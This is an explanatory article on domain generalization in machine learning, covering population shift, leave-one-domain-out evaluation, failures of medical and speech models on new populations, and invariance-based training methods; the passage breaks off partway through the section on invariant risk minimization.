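# Domain generalization across populations: training on some people and deploying on others

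## Training on some populations and deploying on another

Domain generalization is a branch of machine learning that studies how to train a model on data from some populations so that it works on another, from which its developers had no data. For example, a health agency may want to train a classifier on children's records from six countries and use it in a seventh. A speech recognizer trained on the accents of some regions will have users from others. The usual theory of machine learning gives no guarantee in such cases, because it assumes that the data a model is used on come from the same probability distribution as its training data. This assumption nearly always fails between populations, because people in different countries differ in age, diet, genes and wealth, and the clinics and agencies that record data about them differ too.

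The problem took its present form in 2011, when Blanchard, Lee and Scott addressed a task from blood laboratories in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. A flow cytometer measures physical and chemical attributes of individual cells in a blood sample. Before a pathologist can use the measurements, somebody has to mark the cells of the relevant type, such as lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell. Laboratories had archives of cells that experts had marked by hand, but the distribution of cells varies from patient to patient, and a new patient's cells arrive unmarked. Blanchard and colleagues trained on ten patients and tested on 25 others. Their method, which also uses the new patient's unmarked cells, misclassified 2.29% of the test cells, compared with 2.32% for a classifier trained on the ten patients' data merged into one set. Later studies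 often found similarly small gaps between purpose-built methods and simple merging.

Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013) worked on the same kind of laboratory task in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* and called the problem domain generalization. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) used the same name in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, which extends the 2011 work. Researchers never quite settled on a vocabulary, and some use "task" or "environment" instead of "domain".

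### Populations as probability distributions

Take a classifier that estimates from a child's clinic record whether the child has anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin in the blood. X stands for the record (age, weight, diet, how pale the inner eyelid is) and Y for the label, here the result of a blood test. A domain is a joint distribution P(X, Y). It fixes how often each combination of record and test result occurs in a given setting. In this example the settings are countries; elsewhere they are hospitals, languages or, as in the cytometry work, single patients. Any joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

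P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(Y|X) is the probability of anaemia given the record. P(X|Y) describes what the records of anaemic children, and of healthy ones, look like.

Data can differ numerically without coming from different domains. Napoli and Borin (2026) point out in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* that converting pounds to kilograms doesn't change the process that generates the data, whereas new users, devices or recording procedures do. A new set of possible labels creates a different task rather than a new domain.

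The model is a function f that turns a record x into a prediction f(x). A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad that prediction is when the true label is y; the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of f in population i is its expected loss there:

Rᵢ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from Pᵢ

A developer has labelled samples from M source populations and wants a low risk in a target population. Without target data nobody can compute that risk, or even estimate it directly. The default response is to ignore the difficulty. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which in this setting amounts to pooled training, merges all the source data and picks the function with the smallest average loss:

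minimize over f: (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(f(xᵢⱼ), yᵢⱼ)

Here xᵢⱼ is the j-th record from source population i, yᵢⱼ is its label, and n is the total number of records. The formula does not depend on which country a record came from. It weights countries by sample size, so a country that supplies 9,000 of 10,000 records gets 90% of the weight. A common variant averages within each population first and then across populations, which gives every country the same weight.

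### How the new population can differ

Covariate shift means that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Clinics in the new country might see more infants, but a child with a given record is as likely to be anaemic there as anywhere else. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) calls the nearest medical equivalent "population shift" and treats it as fairly benign, because a predictor that is right in one population is also right in the other. That holds only if the source data cover the kinds of children seen in the target country and the model is flexible enough to capture P(Y|X). Muandet and colleagues warn that an approximate solution remains sensitive to changes in P(X) even when P(Y|X) is stable. For example, a straight line fitted mostly to ten-year-olds may predict well for them but poorly for infants.

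Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Anaemia is more common in the new country, but anaemic children there look like anaemic children elsewhere. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of anaemic children and 20% of healthy ones have pale eyelids. By Bayes' rule, a child with pale eyelids has a 43% chance of being anaemic where one child in five is anaemic, and an 82% chance where three in five are. A classifier that learned the lower figure will miss many anaemic children where the higher one applies.

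Concept shift means that P(Y|X) changes, so the correct answer for the same record changes. The new country's health ministry might set a lower haemoglobin threshold for anaemia, and a child just under the old threshold would no longer be labelled anaemic. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, list changed diagnostic criteria, clinical guidelines and outcome definitions as causes, and rank concept shift as the most severe kind of shift. It can also arise when definitions stay the same. If malaria is widespread in the new country and the records don't include it, two children with identical records on either side of the border face different risks.

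These definitions overlap. In the eyelid example, P(Y|X) rose from 43% to 82%, which is also a concept shift if the definition is taken literally. Label shift is distinct because P(X|Y) stays fixed, so the new prevalence and Bayes' rule account for the whole change. The term concept shift is most useful for changes that remain after correcting for prevalence. Abdelsamea and colleagues also list a fourth kind, conditional shift, in which a disease presents differently, so that P(X|Y) changes. This can also change P(Y|X), the probability of disease given the record.

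The standard corrections require information about the target population. To correct for covariate shift, a developer can weight each source record by how much more common similar records are in the target population than in the source, which requires target records. For label shift, Castro and colleagues suggest weighting by the ratio of the new prevalence to the old one, and an epidemiological survey might supply the new prevalence even where no individual records exist. For changes in how annotators assign labels, they see no clear solution without explicit assumptions about the cause of the change, and expect that someone may have to relabel the data. Moving a model between countries probably involves all of these shifts, and a developer with no target data cannot tell how much each contributes.

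### What the developer may see of the new population

Several neighbouring problems share the aim of coping with a new population and differ in what they allow the developer to use.

| Problem | Source data | Target data available in training |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalization | Labelled, usually from several populations | None |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled, from one or more populations | Some, usually unlabelled |
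| Few-shot learning | Labelled, often from other tasks | A few labelled examples |

In the anaemia example, a developer doing domain adaptation has records from the new country without blood tests. A developer doing few-shot learning has perhaps twenty children from that country with test results. A developer doing domain generalization has no data from the new country, and Li, Yang and colleagues (2018) stress in *Learning to Generalize* that the model is not updated after training. This makes the problem harder, but it avoids having to repeat adaptation for every new population. Muandet and colleagues considered that repetition a serious drawback when each patient is a population and time matters. The 2011 formulation is a borderline case, since its classifier is trained without target data but uses the new patient's whole unlabelled sample to make predictions.

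*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) used data from many intensive care units to study how the best approach depends on the amount of data available from the new hospital. With very little, using the model from the other hospitals unchanged worked best. With more, refitting that model worked best, and with plenty, the outside data added nothing. Domain generalization is therefore the right approach early in a deployment, or in places where labels will never be plentiful.

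Without data from the target population, an algorithm must assume that something is the same in the source and target populations, or it would have no basis for prediction. Algorithms differ in what they assume is the same, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) observe in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*.

### Leave-one-domain-out evaluation

A developer who has no data from a population cannot test a model on it, but can treat one of the available populations as if it were new. With data from several countries, the procedure is as follows.

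1. Set aside all the data from one country, say Ghana.
2. Train on the remaining countries, and settle every choice (features, hyperparameters, when to stop training) with their data alone.
3. Test the finished model on Ghana and record the score.
4. Return Ghana to the pool, set aside the next country and train again from the start, until every country has had its turn.

The outcome is one score per country, which researchers usually average. *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (2026) applied the procedure to classifiers for childhood anaemia. It reported AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen anaemic child above a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is chance. Scores on the held-out countries ranged from 0.58 to 0.69. They were highest for Guatemala, whose nutritional profile was close to that of the pooled training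 data, and lowest for Ghana and Liberia, where most models scored below 0.62, though with wide confidence intervals. These scores are weak, but models trained and tested within a single country did only modestly better, so most of the weakness comes from the difficulty of the task and a smaller part from moving to a new country. Separating the two requires a within-country score for comparison, which leave-one-domain-out testing does not provide by itself.

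Evaluation results depend on what is held out of training. *REVELIO* (2025), a study of models that estimate how much load a task places on a person, first tested on new participants while keeping others who did the same task in the training data, which measures transfer to new people within a known domain. Removing the whole target domain from training and model selection lowered the AUC on all four targets, by 0.05 to 0.09 on three of them and by 0.47 to 0.48 on a driving application. The larger drop would take even a perfect model, with an AUC of 1, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. An evaluation across populations can miss such a failure if some members of the target population remain in the training set.

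Target data can also leak in through the choice of hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe a second use of the leave-one-out idea that avoids this. With Ghana set aside for the final test, the developer holds out each remaining country in turn, chooses the settings with the best average score across the held-out countries, and retrains on all the non-Ghana countries. Choosing settings by their score on Ghana gives an oracle result, meaning one that relies on target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept oracle results only if they are clearly labeled, and do not count them as a valid benchmark.

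Even a clean average across countries predicts performance in the next country only if that country resembles a new draw from the same process as the others. It may not, because countries enter datasets when somebody funds a survey there. The average can also hide wide variation. When Muandet and colleagues held out each of 30 patients in turn, the pooled classifier averaged 92.0% accuracy with a spread of 8.2 points, far larger than the difference of about 3 points between it and their best method.

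### One source population or several

Most methods in this field need labelled data from at least two populations. Suppose that in one country anaemic children come mostly from a northern region with its own language. Both the mother's language and a diet poor in iron then predict anaemia. Records from that country alone may give a learning algorithm no basis for choosing between the two predictors. Records from a second country, where diet still predicts anaemia but language does not, provide a basis for choosing diet. With only one source population, every relation meets the requirement of being the same in all source populations.

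Some domain generalization methods also reduce to ordinary methods or cannot run when there is only one source population. The algorithm of Muandet and colleagues penalizes differences between the source distributions. With one distribution, the penalty is zero, and the method reduces to an older dimension-reduction technique that does not distinguish between domains. The meta-learning method of Li and colleagues splits the source populations into two groups at every training step, which is impossible with one population. Training for the worst-served population is the same as ordinary training when there is only one population.

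More records from the same place do not make up for this. Blanchard and colleagues bounded the gap between a classifier's average loss on the source samples and its expected loss over all populations of the same kind. One term of the bound shrinks as each sample grows, but another shrinks only with the number of populations N, in proportion to 1/√N. For that second term, six countries count as six observations, however many children each survey covers. The bound assumes that populations are independent random draws, which real countries are not, so it is useful in practice mainly for showing that the number of populations is the limiting quantity.

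Some researchers train on a single source, and *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, includes that case in its definition of domain generalization. With only one source, a developer can alter the training examples to imitate plausible differences, such as changes of brightness in images, or divide the population by region or clinic and treat the parts as domains. Both methods use the developer's knowledge of what is likely to vary in place of data from other populations.

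Training on several sources does not guarantee good performance on a new target. In *REVELIO*, a model trained on several domains significantly beat the best single-source model in only one of eight comparisons, and it did significantly worse on the driving target. The best single-source model is a demanding baseline because nobody can identify it in advance without target labels. *REVELIO* interprets the results to mean that diverse training protects against an unlucky choice of source but does not ensure transfer.

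### Five positions on what carries over

Domain generalization methods rest on different assumptions about what will carry over to a new population. Some methods learn features whose relation to the label is the same in every source population, on the assumption that this relation will also hold in the new one. Meta-learning methods simulate the change of population during training by treating some source populations as new and favouring updates that also improve performance on them. Worst-group training minimizes the loss in the source population where the model performs worst, in case the target population resembles it. Advocates of broad data and large-scale pretraining expect few populations to be unfamiliar to a model trained on enough varied material. Others hold that a model should receive some information about the new population, such as its unlabelled records, and adjust its predictions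 accordingly.

These positions differ on two questions. The first is whether any special method reliably beats pooled training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found in 2020 that carefully implemented ERM matched or beat its rivals, and in September 2026 Napoli and Borin still found that alternative training objectives rarely outperformed it consistently. The second is whether one model can be right for every population. Under concept shift, the same record has different correct answers in two countries, and a model whose only input is the record can return only one of them.

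## Why models fail on a population they were not trained on

A model that works badly in a new country may have lost accuracy for everyone there, or it may always have worked badly for a certain kind of patient who was rare in the training data and is common in the new country. A drop in accuracy at a new site and a gap in accuracy between groups at one site can each occur without the other.

Skin cancer classifiers are an example of both. In *Predictive Representativity*, Morales-Forero, Rueda and colleagues (2025) trained five image classifiers on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 magnified photographs of skin lesions from Austria and Australia, and tested them on 165 images from Bogotá. The best classifier's AUC was 0.945 on held-out HAM10000 images and 0.847 in Bogotá. Within Bogotá, it was 0.877 for the 107 images of lighter skin and 0.776 for the 58 images of darker skin. This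 gap between the groups is about as large as the drop between the sites, but the gap is not statistically significant with so few images (p = 0.09). The classifier also did worse on lighter-skinned patients in Bogotá than on the original test set, so skin tone cannot account for the whole drop. In *NeuroPlast*, the accuracy of another classifier trained on HAM10000 fell from 81.7% to 65.2% when it was tested on images from Barcelona, where skin tones presumably differ less from those in the training data. The share of melanomas it detected fell from 45.2% to 18.6%.

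A model's accuracy on a new population is easier to predict than its performance gaps between demographic groups. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from Spain, Vietnam and other parts of the United States. Models that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere too. But in five of 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a demographic attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. A developer who has closed a gap in the training population therefore can't assume that it will stay closed in another.

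### Inputs the training data barely cover

Pooled training minimizes average error, so a model can be badly wrong about a rare kind of record with little effect on that average. It largely extrapolates its predictions for such records from other people. In HAM10000, images of lighter skin outnumber images of darker skin by about 20 to 1, according to Morales-Forero and colleagues. One would expect a gap in accuracy from such an imbalance. In *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, Tjiu and Lu (2025) pooled six studies and found a gap, with an AUC of 0.89 for lighter skin and 0.82 for darker skin.

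It is less clear that pigmentation causes the gap. Patients with darker skin also tend to have different lesions, on different parts of the body, and *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* warns that the published literature rarely lets anyone separate these influences from pigmentation or from how the image was taken. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to do so in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*. They took a neural network trained on images of skin cancers and moles, left its weights unchanged, and fitted a simple linear classifier to its internal features for each new task. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, was 0.62 on the familiar lesions and 0.21 on seven categories of mostly non-cancerous conditions, such as eczema and fungal infections, where guessing would give 0.14. The network's features hardly distinguished these conditions from one another. Missing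 labels do not explain the failure, because the linear classifier had labelled examples of the new conditions to learn from.

The differences between skin-tone groups in the same study were 0.10 to 0.18 across four models, with no consistent direction. The cancer network did worst on the lightest skin. This is evidence that having too few images of the relevant diseases can matter more than having too few of darker skin, but the comparison is rough. The skin-tone test had two classes and the disease test had seven, each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images, and all the test images came from the United States.

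Studies of whether general-purpose chatbots are worse at recognizing melanoma in darker skin have had mixed results. *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types* (Housley, Samia and Motaparthi, 2025) tested GPT-4o on 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and found that it was significantly worse in darker skin. *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones* (Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang, 2026) tested a model that OpenAI released in December 2025 on 460 lesions, 92 for each of five skin tones, and found no systematic decline in darker skin. But when GPT-5.2 had only the magnified image, it told malignant from benign lesions correctly just 56% of the time, which is little better than chance, so performing equally across skin tones is a modest achievement. The two studies also used different images, so they don't show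 whether the newer model is fairer.

In speech recognition the differences between populations can be much larger. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (2026) tested how well Whisper-small, a compact speech recognizer from OpenAI, identifies the language of a clip, using 1,000 clips per English accent. The model recognized 98.5% of the US clips as English, 75.2% of the Singaporean ones and 61.4% of the Malaysian ones. Poor coverage of some accents in the training data is a natural explanation, but it can't be confirmed because Whisper's training data are not public. Distance from American speech alone does not explain the results, since the model recognized 98.8% of the Hong Kong clips as English.

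Using a larger model from the same family did not reduce errors for speakers with Indian accents. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Whisper-large-v3 had the lowest overall error rate of the models tested, but its error rate on Indian-accented speech was 19.0%, compared with 17.6% for Whisper-small. About half of its errors on that speech were insertions of words nobody had said, mostly because the model got stuck repeating itself. Such insertions were rare on US accents. Another recognizer, Qwen3-1.7B, had error rates between 4.4% and 8.0% across all six accent groups, so the size of the gap depends on both the model and the speakers.

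Accent can affect the accuracy of speech recognition. *State-Space Models in Efficient Whispered and Multi-dialect Speech Recognition* (2025) reports nearly twice as many word errors for Singapore English as for US English when speakers read the same text. The difference was smaller for a Whisper model fine-tuned on recordings that included Singaporean speakers but no American ones. In unwhispered speech, that model got 0.51% of words wrong for Singapore English and 0.40% for US English.

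### Different base rates

Under label shift, a model can distinguish sick from healthy people equally well in two countries and still give much less reliable answers in one of them. Take a test with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of sick people, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it clears 90% of healthy people. If π is the prevalence, the share of people who are sick, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a positive result is right:

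P(sick | positive) = sensitivity · π / [sensitivity · π + (1 − specificity) · (1 − π)]

For 1,000 people the numbers work out as follows.

| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 200 | 20 |
| Sick people flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Positive results that are right | 69% | 16% |

At the lower prevalence, the test can mistakenly flag many more healthy people, and five out of six positive results are false alarms. Differences in prevalence this large are common in medical data. In the X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used, 38.6% of the images from Stanford show fluid around the lungs, compared with 5.9% of those from Alicante.

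Base rates also explain most of the gap in precision in the Bogotá results. Precision, the share of positive results that are right, was 0.897 for lighter skin and 0.484 for darker skin. The reported sensitivity and specificity imply that 79 of the 107 lesions on lighter skin were malignant, but only 19 of the 58 on darker skin. If malignancy had been as common in the darker-skinned group, the same classifier would have had a precision of about 0.84 there. Low precision reflects false alarms rather than missed cancers, which lower sensitivity instead. Sensitivity was 0.886 for lighter skin and 0.789 for darker skin, but the sample is too small to confirm that difference.

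For a model that chooses among many diagnoses, the mix of conditions plays the role that prevalence plays for a single disease. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) used cases from 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area to test a Google model that ranks 419 skin conditions. The model's top three included the correct diagnosis in 83% of held-out cases from its original sources, but at the new clinics this fell to 74% for photographs taken by clinicians and 71% for those taken by patients. Infections made up a larger share of the new cases, and inflammatory conditions such as acne and psoriasis a smaller share. When the researchers resampled the new cases to match the original mix of conditions, accuracy rose to 84% for clinicians' photographs and 79% for patients'.

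That would suggest that the mix of conditions explains nearly the whole drop, but the reverse test attributes a smaller share to it, since resampling the original test cases to match the new clinics lowered accuracy only from 83% to 79%. The new mix also includes more conditions for which the model had few training examples, so resampling measures the effects of changed base rates and sparse training data together. Adjusting the model's output scores to the new setting, without retraining, recovered 4 points for clinicians' photographs and 8 for patients'. Rikhye and colleagues found no association between errors and age, sex or skin type, although only 63 of the cases with a recorded skin type belonged to the two darkest types.

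Base rates cannot explain every failure of this kind, because a change in prevalence alone does not change sensitivity or specificity. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. At Stanford, one network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, but its sensitivity to oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42% to under 1% at the decision threshold chosen at the NIH. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have the condition, so the oedema patients' scores must have shifted. The network still ranked patients with oedema above most others, but hardly any reached the threshold.

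The opposite error occurred when *NeuroPlast* applied a pneumonia classifier trained on children in Guangzhou to X-rays from Qatar and Bangladesh. The classifier detected 99.4% of the pneumonia cases but correctly classified only 59.4% of the healthy people, though its AUC was still 0.949. AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, so it can be high even when the yes-or-no decisions are poor.

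### Shortcuts that hold only at the training site

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the condition of interest. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is a well-known medical example. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A network trained on images from both had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

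The network could get much of its score by recognizing the hospital instead of detecting pneumonia. A separate network identified the source hospital of more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images, and ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. When Zech and colleagues scored the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, so that recognizing the hospital could not help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It did no worse than this in Indiana, though that result rests on only 39 pneumonia cases. The apparent drop in Indiana therefore came largely from an inflated score on the combined test set.

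An experiment by Zech and colleagues supports this reading. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When prevalence was equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own held-out data. When prevalence differed roughly tenfold, its score on held-out data rose, but its performance in Indiana did not improve. Pooling the hospitals' data created the shortcut here. Within a single hospital's data, hospital identity cannot help predict pneumonia, though the scanner or department can.

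Estimates of how much performance models lose at new hospitals vary widely. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 datasets of X-rays, CT scans, heart traces, lung sounds and clinical notes, and found that the average AUC fell from 0.87 at the hospitals where the models were trained to 0.68 elsewhere. Its chest X-ray network fell from 0.85 in Boston to 0.73 at Stanford. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* tested newer pretrained networks, also trained on the Boston images, and found losses of only 0.9 to 2.7 points at Stanford and the NIH. The comparison is loose because the studies scored different sets of findings, but a large drop between two hospitals is evidently not inevitable.

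### Labels that measure something else in another group

A model can predict its label accurately and still fail because the label is a poor measure of what matters. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The aim was to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the algorithm predicted future health costs, which are easier to obtain. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that white patients incur higher costs than equally sick Black patients because access to care is unequal. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than their health warranted. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that a better measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those given extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

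Checking accuracy by group would not have exposed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a measure. More data on Black patients would not have helped either, because it would only have made the cost predictions more accurate. The size of the effect may be specific to this case, since Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out.

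The same label can mean different things for different groups at one site, and this problem also arises when a model is moved to another place. A model that predicts healthcare costs as a measure of need would misjudge need if it were trained where insurance is universal and used in a country where poor people go without treatment. Diagnoses also depend partly on local resources and clinicians' habits, and judgements such as whether a comment is offensive vary between countries.

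Differences in labels can also make a model look more accurate on a new population than on the one it was trained on. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the average AUC of two unchanged networks was higher in Hanoi than at the NIH, rising from 0.829 to 0.893 for one and from 0.817 to 0.886 for the other. Software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports, whereas five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, and Chapagai and colleagues think the cleaner labels explain the rise. A comparison between sites therefore reflects the quality of the labels as well as the model's accuracy, and better labels at the new site could hide a real loss of accuracy.

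### An unmeasured cause that differs between populations

The label may depend on something the record does not contain, such as malaria in the anaemia example. Suppose, with invented figures, that among children with the same clinic record, 60% of those with malaria and 20% of those without it are anaemic. If 10% of these children have malaria in the training country, a model that doesn't know who is infected will correctly learn a risk of 24%. If half of them have it in the deployment country, the risk for the same record there is 40%. Malaria affects the blood in the same way in both countries, and more records from the training country would not bring the model's estimate closer to 40%.

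Access to health care is often an unmeasured cause of this kind. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke-risk model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with strokes, but they indicate that a person sees doctors often. According to the checklist, such a model may perform differently for people who seldom do. If the model were used in a country where few people are screened for colon cancer, the lack of a screening record would no longer mean the same thing.

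The missing variable can also affect how an input is measured. Pulse oximeters estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that differences in skin characteristics have led to systematic racial bias in their readings. Two patients with the same recorded value may therefore have different amounts of oxygen in their blood. If the record does not include skin tone, a model cannot correct for this, and the correction it would need changes with the population. There are fewer measurements of this kind of failure than of failures from shortcuts or base rates, probably because researchers cannot break down a model's errors by a variable that was not recorded.

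### Why held-out accuracy reveals neither failure

Developers usually test a model on a random sample of their data that they held out of training. This guards against memorization, but the held-out records come from the same clinics as the training records, with the same scanners, prevalence and labelling habits, so the result estimates the model's expected error only in the source population. Ong Ly and colleagues point out that cross-validation, which repeats the procedure with different splits, has the same limitation because every split contains the same biases.

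The gap between validation and test accuracy can be large. *SpurBreast* (2025) used breast MRI scans selected so that the scanner's magnetic field strength correlated with the diagnosis. Networks trained on these scans reached nearly 100% accuracy on validation data with the same correlation, but only about 50% on test data without it. When the diagnosis correlated with ethnicity or menopausal status instead, test accuracy stayed above 70%.

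Overall accuracy can be high even when a model does poorly on a small group. If 5% of the test images show darker skin, and a classifier is right on 60% of those and 90% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 88.5%. Breaking the result down by group would show the difference, but HAM10000 does not record skin tone, so Morales-Forero and colleagues needed the images from Bogotá to find it. Even with group labels, a test set of 1,000 images would contain only 50 of darker skin, enough for only a rough estimate of accuracy on that group. And when the outcome the model is trained to predict is a biased measure, as with health costs, the results can look fair even when broken down by group.

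Ong Ly and colleagues propose a way to roughly estimate, from the source data alone, how well a model will perform at a new hospital. They randomly scramble the pixels of every X-ray, which destroys the anatomy but preserves the overall distribution of light and dark, and train a new network on the result. Its AUC would be 0.5 if anatomy were the only useful signal. It was 0.63 on the Boston X-rays, and the advantage over chance disappeared at Stanford. Subtracting the excess of 0.13 from the ordinary network's AUC of 0.85 gives a predicted AUC of about 0.72 at a new hospital, close to the 0.73 that the network achieved at Stanford. Across all the datasets the estimate was too low by 0.04 on average, but for heart traces it was too low by 0.18. Scrambling would also destroy a printed marker that identifies the hospital, so the test could fail to detect a shortcut based on one.

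Visual explanations appear to be less useful. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction, in the hope that a doctor will notice when the model relied on the wrong ones. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions per network. Adding information from the maps to an error detector based on the model's confidence never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. For one network, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the NIH but fewer in Hanoi.

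A test at another hospital is better evidence than any of these, but it too can miss a shortcut if that hospital's data contain the same one. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* examined classifiers trained on COVID-positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so almost any difference between the sources predicted the disease. Some of the shortcuts the classifiers learned also worked on external data, so a good external score did not prove that they had learned to recognize COVID-19.

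## Methods that look for what stays the same across populations

A second source population can make a shortcut detectable, as in the example of diet and language, but only if the algorithm uses information about which population each record came from. Pooled training does not use this information. Invariance methods use it to look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every source population.

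Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue for this approach in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their example, a classifier must tell cows from camels, and green pasture appears in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Pasture is a strong clue in both countries, but its strength varies, which suggests that it depends on where people took the pictures. The shape of a cow does not vary in this way. A relation that has held across every population in the data is more likely to hold in the next one than a relation that has already changed. Arjovsky and colleagues compare this to physics, where one reason to trust equations in new settings is that they describe both a falling apple and the planets.

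They also connect invariance with causation. Suppose that X₁ is a cause of the outcome Y, and X₂ is an effect of it, such as a symptom:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²
Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The variance σ² differs between countries, but the best prediction from the cause alone is Y = X₁ in all of them. The best prediction from both inputs gives the symptom a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in a country where σ² is 10 and 0.95 where it is 20. Pooling those two countries gives a weight of about 0.94. If clinics in a third country record the symptom on a scale that starts 100 points higher, the pooled model's predictions will be about 94 points too high, while predictions from the cause will be unaffected. But as long as the symptom behaves as before, using only the cause is much less accurate, with mean squared errors of 10 and 20 in the two training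 countries, compared with about 0.9 for the pooled model. The argument for invariance therefore concerns the worst case, and it is strongest when nobody can bound in advance how the new population may differ from the old ones.

The main methods differ in what they require to be the same in every source population. In the table, Φ(X) stands for the features a model computes from a record X.

| Method | Held constant | In the anaemia example |
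|---|---|---|
| CORAL, MMD, DANN | P(Φ(X)), or some aspect of it | Children's features have the same distribution in every country |
| Class-conditional matching | P(Φ(X)\|Y) | The same holds for anaemic and healthy children separately |
| IRM | E[Y\|Φ(X)] | Children with the same features have the same risk in every country |
| V-REx | Rᵢ(f) | The model's average loss is the same in every country |

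### Matching the distribution of features

Feature matching grew out of domain adaptation, where developers match the source data to unlabelled target data. In domain generalization they match the source populations to one another. The model consists of a feature extractor Φ and a classifier w that takes the features as input, and training adds a penalty to the usual loss:

minimize over Φ and w: Σᵢ Rᵢ(w∘Φ) + λ Σᵢ<ⱼ d(i, j)

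Here d(i, j) measures how much the features differ between populations i and j, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares the covariance matrices C of the k features:

d(i, j) = ‖Cᵢ − Cⱼ‖² / 4k²

The squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. Two distributions can have the same covariances and still differ in other ways. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such differences by using a kernel κ, a function that measures how similar two feature vectors are:

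d(i, j) = E[κ(z, z′)] + E[κ(u, u′)] − 2E[κ(z, u)]

The vectors z and z′ come from population i, and u and u′ from population j. The distance is zero if vectors from different populations are on average as similar as vectors from the same population. With a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) replaces the formula for distance with a second network D, the discriminator, which tries to guess from the features which population a record came from. If L is the discriminator's loss, the objective is:

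minimize over Φ and w, maximize over D: Σᵢ Rᵢ(w∘Φ) − λ L(D∘Φ)

The discriminator is trained to lower L, while the feature extractor is trained to raise it and keep the features useful for predicting the label. Ideally, the population cannot be identified from the final features. The class-conditional form compares populations within each class, so the features of anaemic children in Ghana have to resemble those of anaemic children in Guatemala, even if anaemia is more common in one country than in the other.

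### Matching the relation to the label

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, lets the features vary in frequency and requires one classifier to be the best possible in every source population:

minimize over Φ and w: Σᵢ Rᵢ(w∘Φ), subject to w minimizing Rᵢ(w∘Φ) for every i

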